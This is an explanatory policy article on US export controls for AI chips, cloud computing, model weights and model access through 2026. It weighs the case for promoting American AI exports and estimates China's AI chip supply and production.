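# AI exports, safety safeguards and national security

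## What AI does the United States export, and how are those exports controlled?

The United States exports artificial intelligence in four forms: chips that train and run AI systems, computing time on chips that stay in a data centre, the files that make up a trained model, and access to a model that its developer runs. The federal government limits who abroad may have them through export controls, which require a government licence before products, software or technical knowledge can go to certain foreign places or people. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes most of the rules and decides on licence applications.

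US export controls aimed at AI chips began in October 2022. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, had called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI (CSIS, *Where the Chips Fall*). Officials and companies have argued ever since over whether the country keeps such a lead by withholding the technology or by selling it. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) drew on dozens of interviews to sort the people then shaping policy into three camps. Supporters of control wanted to keep the best chips and models within a small club of allies. Supporters of diffusion wanted to get American products into foreign markets before Chinese products became established there. A middle group wanted to trade access for political and technical concessions. Much of the split reflected different forecasts, with people who expected dramatic gains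 in AI within a few years leaning towards control and those who expected slower progress leaning towards diffusion.

Two questions underlie the argument. Does selling AI more freely make a country more secure? As AI systems grow more capable, should the country keep its safeguards, or do they only slow it down against a rival?

### Chips, computing, weights and access

An advanced AI chip is a processor for training or running AI that is powerful enough to fall under US export controls. Export law suits chips better than anything else in AI, partly because they are physical goods that must be shipped and can be inspected. BIS can also define chips by measurement, and it classifies them largely by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on.

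Factories in Asia make most of these chips, so BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The rule also applies to goods unrelated to AI. BIS's *News and Updates* records a settlement of June 2026 in which Bosch, a German company, agreed to pay about $36 million for sending some $72 million of foreign-made sensors and car software to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. The weak point of the controls is diversion, in which a legally exported chip moves on after the sale to a buyer or country that was not allowed to receive it. The United States also restricts the means of making chips, so that China cannot simply produce the chips it is barred from buying. Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) starts with limits on chip-design software in August 2022, two months before the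 controls on the chips themselves.

Cloud companies rent out computing power, so a firm in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia without owning them. For years, export regulations did not cover this remote access. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not apply to supplying computing capacity through the cloud. BIS repeated this view in 2014. As a result, a company that could not lawfully buy a chip could often lawfully rent one.

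On 19 November 2026, BIS narrowed the gap by adding a licence requirement for chips, rather than by treating the rental of computing as an export. Anyone who exports the chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. About 570 chips would supply that amount if each had a TPP of 21,000, the ceiling for chips that BIS will now consider licensing for China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes that operators must count linked data centres together, and that the requirement can arise long after the original sale if an owner switches its chips to serving such customers. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using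 data centres in third countries to get round the existing chip controls. Much of the rule's effect will depend on how well those data centres know their customers, because a company can rent computing just as easily through a shell company.

The weights of a model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the part of a model that fits export law most cleanly, since they are the technology itself. But weights are hard to contain. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a portable hard drive. Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, meaning that its developer lets anyone download the weights, and export licensing cannot recover copies that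 people have already downloaded.

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares the control of AI exports today with the 1990s, when the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the United States had removed most of the restrictions. The comparison is good up to a point, but encryption ran on any home computer, while a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) needs many of the chips that BIS controls. The United States has had one general control on model weights, which was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It covered only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, and it never took practical effect.

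Most users never handle a model's weights, but send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. The developer can end that access within hours, which makes a running model the easiest of all these exports to cut off. Cutting off only foreigners is much harder, and the legal authority to restrict their access is less certain. Wiley explains that BIS has long held that a company exports nothing when it hosts software in the United States and lets foreigners use it, so long as they cannot download the code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to such use. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover it.

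According to Rozenshtein, a model's answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might count as an export even if the service as a whole does not, because the regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Before Congress had settled the question, the Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreigners' access to two models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

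### The law behind a licence

The Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill, authorises nearly all of these controls. It lets the Commerce Department keep a list of controlled items and require licences to export them. It also exempts the department from the usual duty to publish a draft and hear comments before a rule takes effect, which largely explains why the rules change so often. When companies complained about the speed of the October 2022 controls, BIS (2023) replied that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

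BIS uses these powers through the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

The export regulations include a control list that gives each entry a number. Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. Computers that contain such chips fall under 4A090. Until November 2026, the list also had an entry for model weights, 4E091, where the E stood for technology.

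BIS sorts destination countries into groups. The most important group for AI is D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Macau is outside the group, so the chip rules name it separately. Since 17 November 2023, licence requirements have also depended on where the buyer is headquartered, so an exporter needs a licence to sell advanced chips to the Singapore office of a Beijing company. BIS later moved part of this requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule and then announced that it would not enforce that rule, which left exporters asking whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did.

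The Entity List names companies and institutions whose activities BIS considers contrary to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply them even with many goods that other customers can buy freely. In February 2026 the American chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending machines to a listed Chinese company through Korea. The payment was twice the value of the goods, which is the most the law allows.

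When an export needs a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application under a stated policy that affects how likely approval is. Under a presumption of approval the applicant will normally succeed, and under a presumption of denial it will normally fail. In case-by-case review officials weigh the particular sale. A government can therefore make exports to a country easier or harder without changing the list of controlled items. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did this for China. It kept the licence requirement for Nvidia's H200 chip but changed the review policy from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS reasoned that companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal, so it expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year.

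Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export", to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts permanent residents of the United States and people with protected status, such as refugees. The rule greatly affects AI companies because they employ many foreign researchers. If BIS controlled a model's weights, a developer might need a licence before some of its own engineers could work on the model.

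The quickest way to control an export is for a senior BIS official to inform a company by private letter that certain sales carry an unacceptable risk and now require a licence. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes BIS's growing use of these "is informed" letters, including for AI chips bound for China. The letters can cover products that no rule had controlled before. BIS sent some to chip companies in 2022, ahead of the October rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The order to Anthropic took the same form. The drawback of this faster method is that a private letter, unlike a published rule, does not have to spell out criteria that every company can read.

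### Two kinds of safeguard

In debates about AI, "safeguards" can mean either export conditions or model safeguards. An export condition is a security or use requirement that a foreign buyer must meet to receive AI products. For example, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes how BIS began in October 2024 to pre-approve foreign data centres that met its standards for physical security and cybersecurity, so that exporters could ship chips to them without a separate licence each time. A model safeguard, such as testing before release, refusal of dangerous requests or monitoring for misuse, makes the model itself safer to release. Neither kind can replace the other, because data-centre security helps protect a model from theft, while refusals help prevent customers from using it to write malware.

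A government can loosen safety rules while tightening export controls, or do the reverse, and the United States has both loosened and tightened controls within two years. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety, as the Republican platform had promised, ending the requirement that leading developers report their safety tests to the government. That August his administration tightened export controls on equipment for foreign-owned chip factories in China. The factories would now need licences to receive American equipment, which they had previously received without them. BIS intended to grant licences for running existing plants but not for expanding or upgrading them.

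Woodward and Rogoyski report that a June 2026 executive order created a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release. On 10 July, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there to receive advanced AI chips without a licence.

### The main changes, October 2022 to November 2026

BIS announcements are a poor guide to what companies must do. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply with it, but left most of its text in the regulations for another eighteen months. BIS also suspended the Affiliates Rule within six weeks of publishing it, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

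- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- 17 November 2023: Revised chip controls take effect, with more countries and the headquarters test.
- 2 October 2024: BIS opens its pre-approval programme to foreign data centres.
- 5 December 2024: BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips.
- 15 January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights.
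- 25 March 2025: BIS adds 80 organisations to the Entity List, 12 of them for work on AI, supercomputers and AI chips.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the Diffusion Rule and will not enforce it.
- 29 August 2025: BIS ends licence-free equipment shipments to foreign-owned chip factories in China.
- 29 September 2025: BIS issues the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed ones own by half or more.
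- 10 November 2025: BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, with a 25 percent payment to the United States, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) records.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and similar chips for China to case-by-case review.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that the headquarters test still applies.
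- June 2026: An executive order creates a process for government review of frontier models before release.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department requires Anthropic to obtain licences before any foreigner may use its Fable and Mythos models.
- 1 July 2026: Foreign access to Fable resumes.
- 10 July 2026: BIS lets the Emirati government and certain companies receive AI chips licence-free.
- 19 November 2026: BIS restricts remote access, requires chip licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule.

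## Why might selling American AI widely make the United States safer?

Supporters of wide sales argue that the United States is safer when other countries use its technology. The best known is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the advanced AI chips the country exports. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), given to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, sets out three principles. The first is that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is "built on American technology". The second is that it should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. The third is that open models matter to its "freedom to innovate", partly because researchers can examine them and make them safer.

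When chips are scarce, it is hard for the United States to sell to the whole world and also keep the most chips at home. Dean Ball, the main staff author of President Trump's 2025 order on AI exports, responds in Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"* that foreign orders encourage chip factories to expand.

Nvidia profits from these sales. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that senators from both parties questioned Huang about smuggling, and that he acknowledged computers with Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally. But people who don't sell chips make much the same case for exports. *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, proposes "strategic promotion" abroad as a third pillar of American strategy, beside a strong industry at home and controls that keep key resources from China. Most such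 advocates want to sell to third countries and keep restricting China, whereas Huang's principle about the world's infrastructure makes no exception for China.

The case contains four separate mechanisms, and any of them could hold while the others fail.

### Sales pay for research

Designing a leading chip costs about the same however many customers buy it, so extra sales leave more money for the next design. In *The Other AI Race*, Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) expect American companies to invest foreign earnings in research at home and so stay ahead. The American chip industry depends on exports. *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, puts American demand at 19.2 percent of world semiconductor demand in 2024. American companies held 50.4 percent of the market and made about three-quarters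 of their sales abroad.

This counts against export controls only if they reduce a company's sales and it does less research as a result. Nvidia's annual reports allow a rough test. Its financial years end in late January, so the October 2022 controls came about four months before its 2023 financial year ended.

| Financial year | Total revenue | Revenue from China and Hong Kong | China's share | Research and development |
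|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $26.9 billion | $7.1 billion | 26% | $5.3 billion |
| 2023 | $27.0 billion | $5.8 billion | 21% | $7.3 billion |
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $10.3 billion | 17% | $8.7 billion |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $17.1 billion | 13% | $12.9 billion |

China's share of Nvidia's revenue halved, but Nvidia's Chinese revenue more than doubled in dollars because the company designed weaker chips that it could still sell there. Its research spending also more than doubled. Nvidia could have afforded more research, since in financial 2025 it spent about $34 billion on buying back its own shares, over two and a half times its research budget. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for exports of the H20, the chip that Nvidia then made for China. Nvidia's AI chip sales to China fell almost to nothing for the rest of financial 2026, yet its total revenue for that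 year rose to about $216 billion.

These figures cannot show what Nvidia would have earned without controls. They also give only a rough idea of where chips went, because Nvidia sorted revenue by the customer's billing address. Singapore, for example, accounted for 18 percent of revenue in financial year 2025 but less than 2 percent of shipments. Even so, the figures offer little evidence that a lack of Chinese customers left Nvidia's research short of money.

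The argument is stronger for companies that make chipmaking equipment. Applied Materials earned 37 percent of its revenue in China in its 2024 financial year, and would find that revenue much harder to replace than Nvidia would. Nvidia could end up in a similar position if the AI boom outside China ended.

### Foreign users come to depend on American software

Nvidia's chips work with CUDA, the company's own programming software. Developers have written so much code for CUDA that moving to another maker's chips can mean rewriting and retesting much of it. The America First Policy Institute points out that PyTorch, a free and very popular tool for building models, also relies on CUDA, so even open-source work draws people towards Nvidia. Lu and Winter-Levy say switching is similarly hard in cloud computing, because a country that changes supplier has to pay for new infrastructure, new software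 and a retrained workforce. Leicht's *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* also describes a "flywheel effect" in which wide use helps American companies improve their products, which should bring in more users.

Customers can switch models much more easily. Many applications send text to a model and get text back, so a developer can often change models by altering a few lines of code. A foreign data centre full of American chips can also run a Chinese open-weight model. Ball thinks this would be "a strategic loss" even though it would raise chip sales, and he says this is why the 2025 order promotes whole packages.

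Dependence on American AI helps the United States only while customers believe they would lose more by leaving than they might by staying. American officials have tried to reassure these customers while also boasting. In *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios offered the world a "trusted, sovereign AI stack" and, in the next sentence, promised to make America the "indispensable engine" of AI.

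Two months later, in June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, which gave customers a reason to worry. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They advise such countries to negotiate guarantees of access, pool computing with their neighbours and keep open-weight models as a hedge. They conclude that only a handful of states could build their own frontier models, since two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind such systems. Many customers may therefore have to keep relying on American AI long after they want to stop.

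Some countries developed their own satellite navigation systems because they could not rely on the American one. The US military built GPS and, until May 2000, deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than its own. China, whose forces could not count on GPS in a war over Taiwan, launched the first satellites of its BeiDou system in 2000 and completed worldwide coverage in 2020. India began work on a regional system after its 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan. By Indian accounts, Washington refused to give it GPS data during that war. Russia's GLONASS is an exception, because the Soviet Union started it during the Cold War as its own military system.

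Europe is the hardest case for anyone who hopes that dependence on American technology will last. European governments agreed to fund their Galileo satellite navigation system in March 2002, almost two years after the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal and a few months after the Pentagon lobbied NATO allies against the project. They wanted a system that the United States could not switch off, and the better signal made little difference to that. But Galileo offered no services until December 2016. GPS kept its users for a long time, and most phones still use it alongside the newer systems. A country trying to replace American AI would also be chasing a technology that improves far faster than satellite navigation did.

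### American standards and visibility travel with the product

A government that buys American systems is likely to write its rules around them. Lu and Winter-Levy argue that this would give Washington a say when other states regulate data security, privacy and the safety of models. The America First Policy Institute draws a lesson from mobile phones, where the European standard GSM beat the American CDMA. CDMA was arguably the better technology, but more companies adopted GSM, which had over 90 percent of the market by 2014. The example shows that wide adoption can beat quality, but it is less clear that the United States suffered much from losing. Third-generation GSM networks used a form of CDMA, and the American company Qualcomm collected royalties on it.

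Visibility means knowing who is using AI computing and for what. Ball imagines a Mexican drug cartel that starts using AI on a large scale. Governments might want to deny the cartel computing power everywhere, which would be easier if American companies ran most of the world's data centres or if foreign operators followed American security standards. He calls this only a plausible future benefit.

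The benefit depends on who runs the data centre. A cloud company has accounts and payment records and can cut a customer off, but a company that sells chips outright knows little about where they go next. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had developed a technology, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

Leicht finds that governments in South Korea, Germany and France are drawn to "sovereign" AI, and that countries with this ambition often want to own imported chips and run them without an American operator. He thinks they overrate what ownership would give them, since they would still need new chips every few years and somebody else's models. But their preference limits how much Washington will be able to see.

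The encryption controls of the 1990s show a risk of selling products with built-in access for the seller's government. American companies could generally export mass-market encryption only with keys of up to 40 bits, short enough for intelligence agencies to break, but others could break them too. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez cracked a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations. At the end of 1996 the government agreed to allow 56-bit keys if the exporter promised to build in "key recovery", a way for officials to obtain the key.

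Foreign customers had little reason to want encryption weakened for export, and they had other suppliers. By 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The policy also came to endanger Americans' own traffic. Many web servers still supported the weak export keys after the US government relaxed the controls in 2000, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attack called FREAK let an eavesdropper trick browsers into using them.

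### A sale made is a sale a rival does not make

The simplest argument for promotion is that a country that buys AI from the United States will not buy it from China. This holds only if a Chinese company could otherwise have made the sale. For chips, that was mostly untrue when Lu and Winter-Levy wrote in July 2025, because China could not make enough advanced chips for itself and the United States was the only country able to export them in large numbers. A buyer that Washington turned away was more likely to go without advanced chips than to buy them from Huawei.

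Advocates reply that the opportunity is temporary. Leicht thought in 2025 that the United States had a couple of years to win customers before China could export AI systems in volume. But an early American sale blocks a later Chinese one only if the customer still depends on American technology when the Chinese chips arrive, and by then the customer will be replacing its first batch of American chips.

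Chinese companies already compete with American ones in cloud services and AI models. Lu and Winter-Levy report that Chinese cloud companies in Southeast Asia typically charge 20 to 40 percent less than American ones, and that Chinese developers give away capable open-weight models. Selling chips to China itself is different, because any sale that takes business from Huawei also gives Chinese developers more computing power.

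Commercial satellites are the best precedent for restricting exports of a product that foreign rivals can also supply. In the 1990s two American companies, Loral and Hughes, gave Chinese engineers technical help after failed rocket launches. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites onto the list of munitions from March 1999, so that even sales to close allies needed the State Department's approval. European companies already built comparable satellites. Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian manufacturer, advertised a model free of controlled American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one of these, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body, later estimated that American manufacturers had lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009.

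The trade body had an interest in reporting a large number, and the collapse of telecoms investment after 2000 would have reduced orders whatever the export rules. Replacing American technology was also harder than advertised. In 2013 Thales Alenia said that its American suppliers had misclassified components in satellites that were supposed to be free of restricted American parts. Still, the restriction had pushed business towards European competitors without keeping modern satellites from China. Congress relented in January 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's control in November 2014, though the ban on sending them to China remained.

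### Executive Order 14320 and the American AI Exports Program

President Trump made promoting AI exports US policy on 23 July 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14320. The stated aims of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), are to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme of government support for full-stack export packages, in which companies sell chips, data systems, models, security and applications abroad together.

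That October the department asked for advice in a Federal Register notice with 28 questions, including whether the order's list of components needed clarifying. Ball recalls that companies were "less than thrilled", because they had been waiting for the department to give them answers. He blames himself for part of the confusion. He now thinks the order should have invited individual companies to apply, because the order forces companies such as Amazon, which sells many developers' models, to choose partners for no good reason.

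The department kept the groups, which it calls consortia, and took applications from 1 April to 30 June 2026. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) allows a consortium of any size but requires an American company with no foreign parent to lead it. Foreign companies may join unless they are from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, in which case they cannot take part even as subcontractors. A consortium must cover all five layers of the package and name at least one target country or region, but it does not need a buyer.

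The terms on American content are looser than they first appear:

- **Hardware.** Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States. Packages built around Asian-made chips may struggle to reach that figure, but Commerce can approve them anyway.
- **Models.** Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model. For an open-weight model it is enough that a qualifying American company installs, adapts, secures and supports it. An American company could therefore offer a French open-weight model but not a Chinese one.
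- **National champions.** In exceptional cases a foreign company may supply the models or the largest share of the hardware, but only in a package for its own country.

A successful consortium joins a "menu" that American diplomats present to foreign buyers. It may also get help meeting foreign officials, faster review of its licence applications and priority referral to federal lenders. The Commerce Department does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a contract.

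Applicants must describe how they will protect the systems and which American or comparable cybersecurity standards they will meet. They must also explain how they will comply with export controls, even if they do not yet know who the end users will be. These security requirements are weaker than the language of the White House's AI Action Plan, which referred to deals that "meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards" (quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*). Commerce requires no model safeguards, so applicants do not have to test their models for dangerous capabilities, train them to refuse harmful requests or watch for misuse.

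The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026) counted 78 applications. That was three times what the department had expected, according to the Commerce official David Fogel, quoted in IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned of a staff shortage. Commerce had meant to decide within 60 days of finding an application complete, but it named the first 33 consortia only on 16 November.

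By then the administration had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". The software company Salesforce leads one of the 33 consortia. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), this consortium combines Salesforce's cloud system and AI agents with models from Salesforce and other companies. A second round opened on 30 November for companies that already have a particular deal in mind. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, these groups need to supply only the layers that their deal requires.

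### Would the companies have made these sales anyway?

If a company would have made a sale without the programme's help, any security the sale brings is not due to the programme. Salesforce says that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, were building data centres around the world before the government offered to help. Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone had 59 percent of the world's hyperscale capacity by mid-2025, according to Lu and Winter-Levy. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn the administration against "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway".

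Leicht accepts that private companies will build most of the capacity wherever they see a profit. He expects promotion to matter for the rest, such as public services and research in countries where commercial demand is small. Ball says that governments want their critical systems in data centres on their own soil, and that cheap federal loans can cover some of the extra cost of having many small data centres rather than a few large ones. They have in mind places like Nigeria, which had more than 19,000 technology start-ups in 2025 but no full-scale data centre built by an American hyperscaler.

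The America First Policy Institute cites research in which each dollar from the Export-Import Bank, the main federal lender to exporters, added $4.50 to American exports. That is decent evidence that export finance can create sales, though not AI sales in particular. But it is unclear whether the government has enough money. The bank had about $100 billion left to lend in total, and its chair planned to use it for minerals, nuclear energy and natural gas. By comparison, America's five largest builders of AI infrastructure had committed at least $660 billion for 2026 alone. The institute supports the programme but concedes that the programme's incentives are too weak to make large AI companies form consortia for strategic investments.

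In November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) announced the largest recent deal, an agreement to allow exports to Qatar of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars. Qatar can afford the chips without an American loan. It needed Washington's permission to buy them only because of U.S. export controls.

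## How far do chip controls hold China back?

China is the main target of the chip controls. Its companies can buy far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, and its own factories don't make enough to fill the gap. Yet its best AI models are only months behind the best American ones. Supporters of the controls cite the chip shortage, while critics cite how little the models lag.

### How the rules class a chip

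BIS classes AI chips by total processing performance (TPP) and by a second measurement, performance density. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formulas for both. The formula for TPP is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform each second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. These steps make up most of the work of training or running a model. The formula doubles MacTOPS because each step counts as two operations. Many chips can handle numbers of several bit lengths, and the exporter must use the length that gives the highest TPP.

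The formula for performance density is:

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic dies in square millimetres

Logic dies are the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Without a density test, a company could sell China small, efficient chips that stay under the TPP limit, and the buyer could link them together. The controls cover a data-centre chip if it fits any row of this table.

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
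|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,980 × 8, or 15,840. Dividing that by its 814 square millimetres of logic gives a performance density of 19.5. Both figures are more than three times the highest thresholds.

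| Chip | TPP | Logic area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,370 | 814 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,840 | 814 | 19.5 | 4.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | about 1,330 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | about 800 | 10 | 4.0 |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside every row of the first table, with a TPP just under 2,400 and a density just under 3.2. The government therefore had to impose the April 2025 licence requirement by notifying Nvidia directly.

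Huawei needs no American licence to sell at home, but the same formulas can be used to compare its chips with Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip by TPP is still the 910C, from 2025, which has about three-quarters of the H200's TPP and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) puts the TPP of Nvidia's newer B300 at 3.54 times the H200's and 23.6 times the H20's.

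TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. Answering users' requests often depends more on bandwidth than on calculation speed. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H200's TPP but 83 percent of its bandwidth, so it serves users much better than one would expect from its TPP. The January 2026 BIS rule therefore adds a memory bandwidth limit of 6.5 terabytes a second to the TPP ceiling for chips that BIS may license for China.

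### From chips to capability

The computation used to train a model is the number of chips, times the theoretical speed of each chip, times utilisation, times the length of the run. Utilisation, the share of that speed a chip achieves in practice, is usually well below half, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

The research group Epoch AI measures stocks of chips in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, the leading chip of 2022, which can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's stock at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the electric power of its data centres. The whole of China had roughly 2 million at the end of 2025. That total follows from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, whose median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about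 a third of China's stock.

Suppose six Chinese developers share their country's stock of AI chips equally, and each, like OpenAI, uses a fifth of its chips for a 90-day training run at 35 percent utilisation. OpenAI's run uses 340,000 H100-equivalents and performs about 9 × 10²⁶ operations. Each Chinese developer's run uses about 67,000 H100-equivalents and performs 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, a fifth as many.

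Huawei's chips would probably do worse than that. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, although its TPP is 76 percent of the H100's. If performance in training fell short by the same proportion, utilisation would drop to about 28 percent and the size of the run to 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

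A model's quality does not fall in proportion to the computation used to train it. According to McGuire, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, a developer with a fifth of OpenAI's computation is about 13 months behind in the size of training run it can carry out. Better methods can make up some of that time.

The other four-fifths of the chips are also in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* explains that developers use the same kinds of chips for research, training and serving customers. If one of the Chinese developers in the example had a hit product and could spare only a tenth of its chips for training, its training run would be half as large. A chip shortage can therefore hurt a company even when its best model is good, because the company must serve fewer people or use less computation on each question.

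Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. If both sites used the same share of their capacity, a job that took a week at Colossus 2 would take about fourteen weeks at Horinger.

### How many AI chips does China make?

Published estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. McGuire (December 2025) cites a Commerce Department figure of 200,000 AI chips for China, and 300,000 to 400,000 from people who knew Huawei's plans. An earlier estimate of 805,000 comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chip factories and their suppliers.

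| Estimate | Method | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Stocks of foreign parts, factory capacity and yield | 805,000 | Under 1 million without more foreign memory |
| McGuire, December 2025 | Top of the published range he had found, then double it | 400,000 to 800,000 | 1 million to 2 million |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Chips that each source of memory could support | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

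McGuire offered 800,000 Huawei chips as an extreme case for 2025, but that now looks like the best estimate. His conclusion still holds, because even in that case Huawei produced only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025. He expected the share to fall to 4 percent in 2026. Epoch AI also estimates just under 4 percent for 2026, with 6 percent at the top of its range. It expects Huawei's 1.5 million chips to provide the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips to provide that of 23 million.

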